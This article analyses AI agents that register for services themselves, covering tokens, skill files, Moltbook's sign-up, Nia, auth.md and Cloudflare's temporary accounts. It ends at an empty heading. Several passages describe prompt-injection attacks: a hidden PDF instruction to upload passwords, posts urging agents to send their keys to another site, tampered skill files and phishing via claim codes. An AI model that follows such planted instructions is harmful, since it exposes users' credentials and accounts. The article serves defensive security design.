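# AI agents that sign themselves up: API tokens, skill files and the security trade-offs

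## Accounts, tokens and the human steps that agents now skip

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or calling online services, to reach a goal. To use most services, an agent needs an account and a secret that proves it may act on that account. Normally a person arranges both, but some services now let the agent do it, which is called self-registration. The agent reads a page of instructions, sends a request, receives the secret and starts work. Moltbook, a social network for agents, signs up members this way. On 19 June, the hosting company Cloudflare announced its own version in *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026). It lets an agent put a program online before its user has signed up for anything.

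### Tokens

Programs use an online service through its API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses that accept structured requests. An API token is a secret string that a program sends with each request to prove it may use the service. An API key is one kind of token, usually a fixed string that a developer copies from a settings page. Inside the request, a token is just a line of text:

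`Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. The server checks that the token is valid but not who sent it, much as a venue admits anyone with a valid concert ticket that has no name on it. An agent that writes its token into a public log has therefore in effect given the account to everyone who reads the log.

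Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a different design, which requires a signature on each request to its control functions. *AWS API Gateway and the Self-Serve Onboarding It Refuses to Offer* (Lane, 2026) includes a script that computes this signature from a secret key, which never leaves the machine. Seeing one request gives a thief much less than copying the key, which would let the thief sign requests.

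The harm a stolen token can do depends first on its scope, the set of actions and data it permits. Each service chooses its own scope names, such as "read:public" or "write:invoices", and returns an error when a request goes beyond the token's scope. Services do not have to offer narrow scopes.

Expiry is the time after which the token stops working. Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less, so that a leaked token soon becomes useless. A program with a longer job can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. The refresh token must also be kept secret.

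Revocation means cancelling a token before it expires, and how quickly it takes effect depends on how the service built its tokens. Some tokens are little more than reference numbers that the service looks up on every request, so deleting the record cancels the token. Others carry their permissions inside them under a digital signature. A server can accept these without contacting the server that issued them, so it may keep accepting them after they have been cancelled. For these tokens, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) suggests either an extra channel between the two servers or short lifetimes.

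Revocation also requires a person or process that knows the token exists and cancels it, but often there is none. For its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, the security company GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026.

OAuth is the usual way to give a program a token without giving it a password, and the problem it solves is older than agents. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the core document of the standard, has the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. If she hands over her password, the printing service has to store it and can reach everything in her account. She can end that access only by changing the password, which locks out every other program she gave it to. With OAuth, the printing service sends her browser to a login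 page that the photo site trusts. She logs in there and approves the request, and the printing service receives a token with its own scope and lifetime. OAuth is, in short, delegated access that a person approves in a browser. (The 2012 version is still the standard. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, had a successor in draft as of September.)

### Skill files and prompt injection

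The printing service makes the requests that its developers wrote into it. An agent chooses its requests as it goes, often based on text it has just read. One source of such text is the skill file, a document, usually named SKILL.md, that tells an agent how to do a task or use a service. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents can find and load as needed. Anthropic made the format an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

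Li and colleagues give a skill for handling PDF files as an example. The file starts with a short header containing the skill's name and a description of when to use it. The rest is instructions in ordinary prose for running a script called extract.py and saving the results to a particular location. At startup, the agent loads only the headers of its skills. If the model matches a request to one of them, the agent reads the whole file, then opens other files or runs scripts as instructed. The model receives a script's output but never its code.

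A service can also write a file like this for agents it has never dealt with. This onboarding document describes how to register and get a token. Cloudflare's *auth.md*, an early example, begins "You are an agent" and for now mostly points agents to the sign-in methods Cloudflare already supports.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose the PDF in the example contains an instruction in tiny type to upload the user's saved passwords. A human clerk would see it as a strange part of the document. A language model receives the user's request, the skill file and the PDF as text, and processes it all the same way. Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers dealt with it by sending the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that data could never run as a command.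 Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation. Whether an agent follows the planted instruction depends on the model and the software around it. They report that models differ under identical attacks.

### Three points at which a person can take part

A person can be involved in opening the account, issuing the token, or approving the agent's actions. The last of these is per-action approval, a rule that a person must accept each action, or each action of a given kind, before the agent performs it. People use "human in the loop" for all three, which causes confusion because a service can drop one and keep the others.

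Onboarding is the only part of using Metadata, a platform for running marketing campaigns, that still needs a person, even though its developer page is titled *Autonomous onboarding*. According to the page, a person signs in, creates one key under the settings menu and puts it where the agent can read it. The agent can then use all 160 of the platform's tools without a person approving each action. Metadata acknowledges that the agent cannot open its own account or create its own key, because it has not yet built a way to do either, though it plans to.

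That is the step that involves money. Metadata marks 39 of the 160 tools as destructive, which means they delete or archive things, launch campaigns or move budget. Another 65 only read data. The company advises developers to start unattended agents on the read-only tools, and to either require human approval for the destructive ones or block them. This is advice to whoever sets up the agent, and the key gives access to all 160 tools whether or not they follow it.

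If Metadata also let agents create keys inside an existing account, a customer would still be responsible for the account and pay its bills, but nobody might have decided what each key could do or know how many there were. AWS already allows something close to this. Lane's script creates new API keys by itself if it starts with credentials from an existing AWS account.

If agents could open their own accounts, Metadata would have customers it had never met, possibly thousands from one machine, with no obvious person to bill or ban. The agent's owner could still insist on approving every campaign launch. Without that approval, even an agent with a properly vetted account could spend the whole budget overnight.

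### The case for removing the human step

Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, write that a sign-up process is merely annoying when a developer is sitting next to the agent. For an agent in the background it is "a hard stop", because no one is there to click through a dashboard or answer a multi-factor prompt. They add that agents work by trial and error and need cheap, disposable places to test what they have written. They also warn that an agent that gets stuck may take its work to another host, which gives Cloudflare a commercial reason to offer temporary accounts, and presumably an important one.

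In *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), WorkOS, which is promoting a sign-up protocol for agents, starts from the moment a service refuses an agent's request because it has no valid token. The agent can give up or ask its user to stop work, open an account in a browser, generate a key and paste it back. Zuplo, a company in the API business, mentions a shortcut in which the user shares a long-lived personal token, but if that token leaks, whoever finds it can reach everything it covers. People may put up with this for one service, but Zuplo considers an agent that needs fifteen services to finish a task.

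Few services have built an alternative. Lane complains that AWS API Gateway has no registration address that a stranger, human or machine, can call. API Evangelist's *Automated Agent Onboarding Is a Naftiko Capability, Not a Gateway Feature* (2026) reviewed the major API gateways, which companies use to manage keys and traffic for their APIs. The leading ones could all create an account, issue a key with limited scope and cap the rate of requests, but none let an arriving agent do all of this with a single request.

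Most of these writers have a product or a protocol to promote, and none of them counts how often agents stall. Surveys help a little. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025 how their organisations gave agents access. Of these, 44% said they used or planned to use static API keys, and 43% said the same of usernames with passwords. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) surveyed 228 professionals in January, and 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need. A third did not know how often agents' credentials were replaced. In Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, every organisation surveyed used some persistent credential for its agents, and only 45% also used short-lived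 ones.

Strata and Aembit, which sell identity software for agents, paid for the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the results agree that long-lived keys are common and that agents often have too much access. The reasons are not clear from the results. A key in a company's system may have been issued by the IT department rather than pasted in by a frustrated user. It is plausible that sign-up forms drive people to paste in broad keys, but none of these surveys measured whether they do.

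The argument also has a gap, because removing the person keeps the agent from stalling but doesn't in itself make the token safer. A pasted key is dangerous because it grants broad access and lasts a long time, and a person can instead create a narrow token that expires in an hour. Cloudflare's *auth.md* tells agents to use scoped tokens and not to ask users to paste them into chat. An agent that registers itself may well get a token that never expires.

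Self-registration has one security advantage, which is that a new account starts empty. A thief who steals its token gets only what the agent has put there, whereas a key pasted in by the user may open an account holding years of their data. Cloudflare goes further by deleting its temporary accounts after 60 minutes unless a person claims ownership of them.

### What the human steps protected

The drawback is that the person signing up also provided some security, often without thinking of it that way. Someone who opens an account typically leaves an email address or a payment card, accepts the terms, and spends a few minutes on the form, which is a serious obstacle only for someone opening thousands of accounts. A service that drops the form needs other ways to slow down mass sign-ups and to find somebody responsible when an account causes trouble. Finding who is responsible is already hard.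 In the autumn 2025 survey, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments. SC Media gives the example of an agent that handles expense claims with one static key. The log shows that the agent called the expenses service, but not whose claim it was working on.

When a person creates a token, they have a chance to choose its scope and expiry, and at least one human knows it exists. Judging by the 74% figure, people often waste that chance. Token creation may be the easiest of the three steps to replace, since a service can issue narrow, short-lived tokens by default and widen them only after a person has confirmed the account.

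Approval is the only step at which anyone looks at what the agent is about to do, though it can be a weak check. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in skills, in which the user approves a skill once, largely on the basis of its description, and that approval then covers anything the skill directs in later sessions, even if its author has since rewritten it. But approval still matters. If an injected instruction led an agent to launch a campaign on Metadata, the request would come from a real customer's account with a valid key, so neither the account nor the key would reveal a problem. If no person reviews the launch, something else has to stop it, or the key must not allow campaign launches.

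## One registration from start to finish: the Moltbook skill file

Moltbook is a forum, laid out much like Reddit, whose members are AI agents. People may watch but are not meant to post. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 for users of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer and gains new abilities from skill files.

### From one sentence to a working key

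In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), Willison shows Moltbook's home page as of 30 January. It gave people one sentence to send to their agent, roughly "read skill.md and follow the instructions to join". The agent would then sign up and send back a claim link, and the person would post a tweet to prove ownership.

The agent starts by downloading the file. In the early version, it then created a folder and saved four documents there, including the skill file itself. The encrypted connection confirms that the agent has reached Moltbook's domain, but not that the instructions are harmless, so anyone able to edit the file could instruct every agent that joined. Agents also return for new instructions on a schedule, so that person could keep instructing them long after sign-up. An attacker with no access to the site could circulate the same sentence with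 a lookalike address.

The agent then sends a registration request, which *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes as a single API call without authentication. The agent has no key to authenticate with yet. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reported that at launch Moltbook didn't limit the rate of registrations or test whether an "agent" was an AI, so a short script could register as easily as a language model could.

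Moltbook replies with three secrets. Wiz published a database record containing them, which looks like this with the values shortened and the other fields removed:

```
{
  "api_key": "moltbook_sk_...",
  "claim_token": "moltbook_claim_...",
  "verification_code": "claw-..."
}
```

The agent needs the API key for its later requests. The claim token lets a person take ownership through the claim link, and the verification code goes into that person's public post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) points out that anyone who had the key could post as the agent, which makes it a bearer token in practice.

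An attacker who intercepts the reply gets all three. Besides posting as the agent, they could try to claim it before the real owner does, because Moltbook has no record yet of who the real owner is. HOL's *Moltbook Registration* describes a broker in a similar position, which can register an agent on Moltbook while adding it to another directory. If the broker makes the request, it presumably receives the key first.

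A language model doesn't retain a key between sessions, so the agent has to store it somewhere. Moltbook's skill file contains an instruction to save it in a plain-text file on the owner's computer. Other software running under the owner's login, including a script that came with a different skill, can usually read that file because nothing checks which program opens it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) analysed five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials and identified four types of failure, including this kind of storage. In *Agents run amok*, Kirk (2026) argues that agents shouldn't keep long-lived keys in plain-text files and should get short-lived tokens from an intermediary instead. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the advice is sound.

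A stolen Moltbook key does limited damage by itself, since the thief can only act as somebody's agent on a forum. But the same computer may hold much more valuable keys. Kirk describes an agent that introduced itself on Moltbook as having access to its owner's calendar and smart-home controls.

### What the claim proves about the owner

The agent now sends the claim link to its owner, who has to trust that it is the right one. An agent influenced by an attacker could instead send a link to a fake login page, just when the owner is expecting a link.

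In the current version, the owner confirms an email address and then publishes a post on X. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of the wording: "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook". The two checks show that somebody with the link could read mail at one address and post from one X account. This gives Moltbook a person to contact and means a spammer has to make some effort to register.

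It doesn't establish the person's legal name or rule out a bought or stolen X account. It also doesn't show that the claimant controls the agent from day to day, since anyone else with the key can use the agent without access to the X account. Ownership didn't keep the number of agents down in the first days. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner.

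The public post has a drawback for honest owners because it links whatever the agent writes to their account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* used such links to match 10,659 agents with their owners and collected 69,559 of the owners' other tweets.

Most registrations stop before a human owner is verified. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, of which 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified human owner. These are Moltbook's own figures, and many of the unverified accounts may never have done anything.

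It is unclear whether an unclaimed agent can post. HOL describes a "pending claim" state that lasts until a person finishes the process, which suggests it can't. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) calls the link to a human operator optional. If unclaimed agents can post, the claim is closer to a sign that an agent has a human operator than a requirement for taking part.

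### What it leaves open about the agent

Even a completed claim doesn't show that the member is an AI agent. The owner can take the key and post by hand, or give it to an ordinary script.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how common human involvement was. OpenClaw agents wake up at set intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while prompts from a person would make its timing less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had the regular pattern, 54.8% had a clearly irregular one, and the rest fell in between. The method can't show that a language model runs a regular account, since a simple script on a timer would post just as regularly.

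Moltbook now has a direct test, a sort of reverse captcha. After submitting a post or comment, the agent may receive a short arithmetic problem written in words and scrambled with stray symbols. The instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tell the agent to clean up the text, find two numbers and an operation, and send the answer within five minutes. They warn that ten failures will get the account suspended.

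This stops the simplest scripts, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person can solve the problem or have a language model do it. The rest of the posting can still be automatic.

A better puzzle would only partly help. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) built one from reports of several hundred words, with questions that require working out how the facts relate. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, while two simple scripts managed 21% and 4%. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards. More frequent tests make that more expensive but also slow down honest agents. An attacker may also be willing to use a language model throughout.

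### The warning never to send the key elsewhere

Moltbook's skill file tells the agent never to send its key to another domain, which is a real danger. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts as malicious, a category that includes attempts to collect credentials as well as scams and harmful commands. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. Some may have been dummy keys, and the count doesn't show whether anyone had tricked the agents into posting them.

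The rule is only an instruction to the model. If a post contains a request to submit the agent's key to another site for a "security check", the model has to recognise the conflict and follow the skill file. If it follows the post instead, nothing in the registration sequence blocks the request. *Agent Authenticator* describes the general problem that content that subverts an agent can also subvert a safeguard running inside it.

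An agent may also have access to the key file without having read Moltbook's warning in that session. Many agents load only the headers of their skills at startup, so an agent booking a flight could open a malicious web page without having loaded the warning.

None of these studies measured how often agents obey this rule. Willison wrote in January that newer models were better at refusing malicious instructions but "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". Zerhoudi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. Agents largely ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in their routine. But this is weak evidence about a ban on sharing secrets, which a model may well follow more reliably.

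A closer comparison is the ban on promoting cryptocurrency in Moltbook's main community, which was added to the skill file on 14 February. Daily crypto posts there fell by 83%, but total posting also fell, so crypto's share only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the change a content filter, so software may have caused part of the drop. Either way, many agents kept posting about crypto, quite possibly because their owners wanted them to.

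A program outside the model could instead enforce the rule by holding the key and attaching it only to requests to Moltbook's domain. An attacker might still persuade the model to contact another site, but the program would not attach the key to that request.

### What has changed since launch

Moltbook still uses the same basic sequence, although it added several checks in its first weeks. The first disruption came within days, when an exposed database forced the site offline for about 44 hours. Moltbook reset every agent's key, and according to Li, owners then had to manually reconfigure agents that had joined with almost no human effort.

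On 8 February, Moltbook began limiting new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day actions per agent fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, so nearly all of the reduction was in other activity. The average of 3.57 is still above the stated limit of three, so either Moltbook didn't apply the limit to everyone or the researchers counted the first day differently.

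The arithmetic test entered the skill file on 25 February. Over the following week, daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its guidance on following other agents at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the test's effect, but the test wasn't enough to keep spam down. The test may have been in use before it appeared in the file, since 60.3% of posts in the week before 25 February already carried a "verified" label.

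The email check is harder to date. Moltbook's home page on 30 January mentioned only the tweet, but Wiz found owners' email addresses in the database a day later. By April, Zerhoudi and colleagues described verification by both email and X. Moltbook may have collected addresses from the start and only later required owners to confirm them as part of the claim.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was hiring Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr. Digital Today reported that a few days later Moltbook revised its terms to make users fully responsible for their agents and to set a minimum age of 13. The registration steps seem to have stayed in place after the purchase. Exame reported in October that a person still directs an agent to the instruction file, the agent receives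 a key and a claim link, and the owner confirms an email address and posts a code on X.

Moltbook seems to enforce its posting limit unevenly after sign-up. The public limit is one post every 30 minutes, but Exame found three accounts posting about every three minutes. Exame couldn't tell whether they had special permission or Moltbook had stopped applying the limit.

### A key that starts read-only

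Nia, a service that indexes code and research papers so that agents can search them, uses a clearer boundary between a new account and a verified one. The agent asks its user for an email address and an organisation name, then sends both:

```
POST /v2/auth/signup
{"email": "dev@example.com", "organization_name": "Acme"}
```

The reply contains a working key straight away, along with some account identifiers omitted here:

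```
{
  "api_key": "nk_...",
  "verified": false
}
```

With this key, the agent can search material that is already indexed, but it can't add or delete anything. Nia also sends a six-digit code to the email address. The user gives the code to the agent, which sends it to Nia with the key, and Nia lifts the restriction.

Unlike Moltbook's warning, the restriction is enforced on Nia's servers, so a model that misunderstands its instructions, or follows an attacker's, still can't delete anything with an unverified key. Nia can also let an agent start useful work while its user looks for the email.

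Because verification upgrades the key instead of replacing it, a thief who obtains the read-only key before verification gains full access when the agent does. Issuing a new key after verification would avoid this, but the agent would have to store a second secret.

The code is fairly hard to guess. Nia allows ten attempts per code, which gives an attacker one chance in 100,000 of guessing it, and the code expires after 15 minutes. But an attacker can request three new codes every ten minutes. If each code allows another ten attempts, that makes 4,320 guesses a day and about a 0.4% chance of success. The owner of the address would also receive more than 400 emails that day, which would be hard to miss, and a correct guess would only give the attacker a new account in the owner's name.

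Reading the code proves only access to a mailbox, although Nia says it is enough human involvement to prove identity. An agent with permission to read its user's email could find the code and finish the process alone. That may be fine for an indexing service, but a service that needs a person's consent would have to ask for it another way.

After verification, the agent and its user are again responsible for storing the key safely. Nia's *Agent Onboarding* warns against printing keys in shared logs. Yet the prompt Nia gives users to paste into their agent ends by asking for a summary "including the credentials", which puts the full-access key into the conversation.

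## Protocols that let an agent open an account

Moltbook and Nia each designed their own sign-up sequence, so an agent that can join one has to follow a different process to join the other. Three larger schemes appeared in 2026. In April, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe announced a scheme in which Stripe vouches for the user and supplies a way to pay. In May, WorkOS released auth.md, a protocol that any service can adopt. In June, Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts, which let an agent work for an hour without anyone vouching for it.

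### auth.md: finding the way in

auth.md is the most elaborate of the three. It starts when an agent calls a service without a token and gets the reply 401, the standard code for a request without valid credentials. The reply includes the address of a file about the service:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://api.example.com/..."
```

That file names the server that issues the service's tokens. The agent gets a second file from that server, which lists the registration address and the kinds of registration the service accepts. Both files are structured data. The protocol takes its name from a third file, written in prose for a language model to follow. WorkOS's *The auth.md file* tells agents to rely on the structured data if the prose contradicts it.

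If the agent's provider can vouch for the user, the agent next sends the provider's statement. If the agent knows only the user's email address, it sends that. If it has neither, it can register anonymously. A service can turn off any of these methods.

### Registering on the agent provider's word

The agent provider is the company that runs the agent's platform and knows which user the agent acts for, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its statement is an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), a format that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards, still has in draft. WorkOS's *For apps*, the guide for services, sets out the messages:

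1. The agent asks its user for permission to reveal their identity to the service.
2. The agent asks the provider for an ID-JAG made out to that one service.
3. The provider signs it and returns it, and the agent sends it to the service's registration address.
4. The service finds the provider on its list of trusted providers, downloads the provider's public keys and checks the signature.
5. The service finds or creates the user's account and replies with a signed statement of its own.
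6. The agent exchanges that statement for an access token.

The last exchange allows the access token to be short-lived. In WorkOS's examples the token lasts an hour, after which the agent presents the same statement again to get a new token. The statement works much like a refresh token, and the agent has to keep it just as secret.

In step 4, the service also checks that the ID-JAG is addressed to it, hasn't expired, hasn't arrived before, and contains an email address or phone number that the provider has verified. The user must have logged in to the provider recently, by default within the past hour. A recent login doesn't show that the user was present when the agent asked to register, since the agent may have been working alone for 50 minutes. Step 1 should cover this, but the service sees only the provider's signature and can't tell whether anyone asked the user.

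Step 5 puts existing accounts at risk. If the service accepted a provider's statement without further checks, any provider on its list could issue one for victim@example.com and take over that person's account. So the first time a provider's statement matches an existing account by email or phone, the service returns another 401 and requires the user to sign in and confirm the link. After that, it recognises the provider's identifier for that user and lets the agent in without another confirmation.

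People without an account get less protection. WorkOS suggests that the service create one based on the provider's assertion, or refuse if it normally sets up customers by hand. An attacker who compromised a provider could therefore open accounts in strangers' names. If one of those strangers later signed up with the same address, the attacker's link might already be attached to the account. WorkOS tells services to treat their list of trusted providers as security-critical.

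### Registering by email, or with no user at all

An agent whose provider can't issue ID-JAGs can send its user's email address instead. This gets it no access yet. The reply, with some fields removed, looks like this:

```
{
  "claim_token": "clm_...",
  "claim": {
    "user_code": "123456",
    "expires_in": 600,
    "verification_uri": "https://..."
  }
}
```

The agent passes the code and the link to its user. The user opens the link, signs in to the service under that email address (or creates an account), and types in the code, which expires after ten minutes. Meanwhile, the agent checks with the service about every five seconds to see whether the user has finished. It then receives an access token and the signed statement. Many people have logged in to a streaming app on a television in a similar way.

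Here the user proves their identity by logging in to the service itself. WorkOS's *User claimed* lists this as an advantage, because any second factor or company sign-on that the service normally requires also applies to the claim.

With anonymous registration, the agent sends nothing about a user and can get a token immediately. The service decides what that token permits. In WorkOS's example, the agent can read data at first but write only after a claim. WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, the documentation for its hosted version, recommends offering only the email method where data belongs to individual users.

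To claim an anonymous account, the agent supplies an email address and the user completes the same sign-in and code steps. Only someone signed in under that address can complete the claim, so a stranger who intercepts the link and the code can't take the account.

A thief who copied the agent's credentials before the claim is harder to shut out. WorkOS tells services to cancel the earlier access tokens when the claim completes, but later in the same guide it warns that a token captured before the claim keeps working afterwards with wider permissions, and suggests forced replacement. The warning may be left over from the first version, which upgraded the agent's key in place, as Nia does.

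Cancelling the tokens may not be enough either. According to the guide, the service looks up the account's current status whenever an agent presents its signed statement, so an old, unexpired statement would produce a token with full permissions. The claim token also needs protection, because anyone who has it can ask whether the user has finished and collect the new credentials.

WorkOS's guide suggests limiting anonymous registrations to five an hour from one internet address and 100 an hour across the whole service. For registrations with ID-JAGs, the limits are 60 and 1,000. At 100 an hour, Moltbook would have needed about 20 months to reach the 1.5 million agents it had within days. But an attacker with 20 addresses could use up the whole allowance and lock out honest newcomers. The guide also tells services to let registrations through if the counter fails, which puts availability ahead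 of strict control.

### Which way the code travels

In the first version of auth.md, the code went in the opposite direction, from the user to the agent. According to WorkOS's original diagrams, the agent submitted an email address and the service emailed the user a one-time link. The link opened a page showing a six-digit code. The user read the code to the agent, which sent it to the service. The diagrams show no sign-in between opening the link and seeing the code, so an agent that could read its user's email could have opened the link itself and finished the claim without the user knowing.

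Lumar's *auth.md* page (2026), part of a guide to standards for agents, reports that version 0.6.0 moved the email method into its own category on 10 June. In the current guides, the service never emails the code. It returns the code to the agent, which shows it to the user. The user then types it into the service's page and, as WorkOS puts it, "not back to the agent". *Agent authorization*, the instructions for agentcommunity.org, also has the service return the code to the agent.

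WorkOS added agent registration to AuthKit, its hosted sign-in product, on 4 August, according to the changelog entry *Agent Registration* (2026). AuthKit still uses the old direction, in which the user reads the code back to the agent, according to its documentation. WorkOS's *Teaching your API to onboard AI agents* (2026) and the instructions published by tester.army describe the same direction. The current protocol has the user type the code instead, so an agent will meet both versions and has to follow whichever one the service uses.

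AuthKit makes the user sign in before it reveals the code. An agent with access to the mailbox can't complete that step unless the service's login relies on email. The sign-in fixes the larger security flaw in the May version, regardless of how the code is sent afterwards.

The direction still matters because it affects users' habits. Banks have spent years telling customers never to give a login code to anyone who asks. Users who read a code into a chat are doing what their banks warned against, and a scammer posing as their assistant could make the same request. If users only ever enter codes on the service's own page, they can treat any request to hand one over as suspicious.

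Under the current direction, an attacker can start a registration with the victim's email address and send the victim the link and code with a plausible message. The link leads to the real service and the victim signs in under the right address, so the email check passes. When the victim types in the code, the attacker's agent gets the token. Under the old direction, the attacker would still have needed to get the code from the victim.

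A clear description of who is asking would help, but it is hard to provide. With an ID-JAG, the service can show the provider's name from its own trusted list. But at agentcommunity.org, an agent registering by email supplies its own name, and an attacker can choose a reassuring one. The current direction still seems better, mainly because people can remember the rule "never give the agent a code".

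### Withdrawing access

auth.md has two ways to withdraw access. An agent can cancel an access token, for instance after printing it in a log by mistake. The signed statement stays valid, so the agent can get a new token, but so can a thief who has the statement. The agent provider can go further and send the service a signed notice that cancels the registration, including the statement and every token obtained with it. The agent finds out when its next exchange fails, and has to register again.

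If a user claimed the account without a provider's help, no provider exists to send that notice, so the service has to give the user a way to disconnect the agent. WorkOS also recommends an emergency control that cancels all of a customer's agent credentials at once.

AuthKit adds a choice between short-lived tokens, which a service can check by itself, and durable API keys, which it has to check with WorkOS. Cancelling a key can therefore take effect sooner than cancelling a token, but a key that nobody cancels may work for much longer.

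### Stripe vouches and pays

In the Stripe scheme, as Cloudflare (2026) describes it, the user first installs Stripe's command-line program with the Projects extension, logs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent can then request a catalogue of services and pick one, such as domain registration.

Stripe tells Cloudflare who the user is. If Cloudflare has no account for that email address, it creates one and returns an API token to Stripe's program, which stores it for the agent to use. If the user already has a Cloudflare account, they approve access through the ordinary OAuth process. As with auth.md, the vouching company's identification of the user is enough only to open a new account.

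For a purchase, Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number. If the user hasn't given Stripe a card, the agent asks them to add one. The user must also accept Cloudflare's terms. Apart from these steps, the agent can open the account, buy a domain and put an application online without human help.

The agent can't do anything until a person has logged in to Stripe, but after that it can do a great deal. The login shows whose account it is, but not that the user wanted a particular domain. If an injected instruction led the agent to buy one, Stripe would vouch for that purchase too.

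The main protection is a default spending limit of $100 a month per provider. That would stop an agent from buying dozens of domains at typical prices, though it might still buy several that nobody wanted. An agent using five providers could spend $500 a month, and Cloudflare's announcement mentions no combined limit.

It is also unclear from the announcement whether the $100 limit stops an application that uses services charged by usage, or only stops the payments. Such an application can run up charges long after the agent has finished. Cloudflare suggests budget alerts for users who raise the limit, but an alert doesn't stop the spending. In InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment*, Willison complains that Cloudflare still has no hard billing caps for Workers, its service for running programs.

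Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place. For example, a company that makes a coding agent could vouch for its customers and obtain Cloudflare accounts for them. Cloudflare asks such companies to contact it, so presumably it decides which ones to trust. Cloudflare already plays a similar role for PlanetScale, a database company, by letting Cloudflare customers create PlanetScale databases and pay with their existing payment method.

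### An account that lasts an hour

An agent can open a temporary Cloudflare account without anyone logging in. If the agent tries to put a program online with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, while logged out, Wrangler prints a message suggesting that it rerun the command with `--temporary`. Chatterjee and colleagues added this message because an agent would otherwise have no reason to know that the option exists.

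On the second attempt, Wrangler solves a computational puzzle and receives an API token and a claim link. It then uploads the program and prints the program's public address. In the demonstration by Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent fetched the page to check the result, then changed the program and uploaded it again to the same account.

The puzzle is a proof of work, which makes the requester use computing time. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, Cloudflare sends a random starting value, and the requester runs it through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled value of fixed length. The requester then repeatedly runs the result through the same function. Cloudflare's example has 8,000 segments of 2,000 steps each, or 16 million steps.

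Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up a single puzzle. The requester saves the value at the end of every segment and sends back all the saved values, about 256 kilobytes. This presumably lets Cloudflare recompute a few segments instead of repeating the whole chain.

A processor core that manages a million steps a second would need 16 seconds per puzzle and could solve 5,400 a day. Ten cores working in parallel could solve 54,000. The puzzle makes mass sign-ups more expensive but wouldn't stop them, so a lot depends on Cloudflare's other defences. The company limits how fast anyone can create temporary accounts, though the documentation gives no figure, and may reject requests that fail further checks.

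The account is limited. An agent can upload up to 1,000 files of at most 5 MiB each and create one database of up to 100 MB. It can publish programs only on Cloudflare's shared workers.dev domain, and it can't buy a domain. These limits are reasonable for testing, but they still allow an agent to host a fake login page, which can do its damage in well under an hour.

The first person to use the claim link becomes the owner. They have to sign in to Cloudflare, but can use any account because the link, unlike the one in auth.md, isn't tied to an email address. Wrangler prints the link in its ordinary output, so an agent could easily paste it into a public bug report. Cloudflare tells platforms to treat the link like a bearer credential and keep it out of logs.

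The owner has to open the link and complete the claim within 60 minutes, or Cloudflare deletes the account. The argument for temporary accounts was that background agents have nobody around to help them, but that also makes the deadline easy to miss. If an agent finishes at three in the morning, the link will probably have expired by the time its user wakes up. The agent can upload the program again to a new account, but anything stored in the old database is gone.

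Cloudflare seems to handle the change of ownership better than Nia does. Claiming the account doesn't make the temporary token permanent. The user has to log in to continue with Wrangler, and a platform needs separate approval through OAuth to make later changes. A thief who copied the temporary token therefore shouldn't keep access for long.

### Whether a code proves that a person is present

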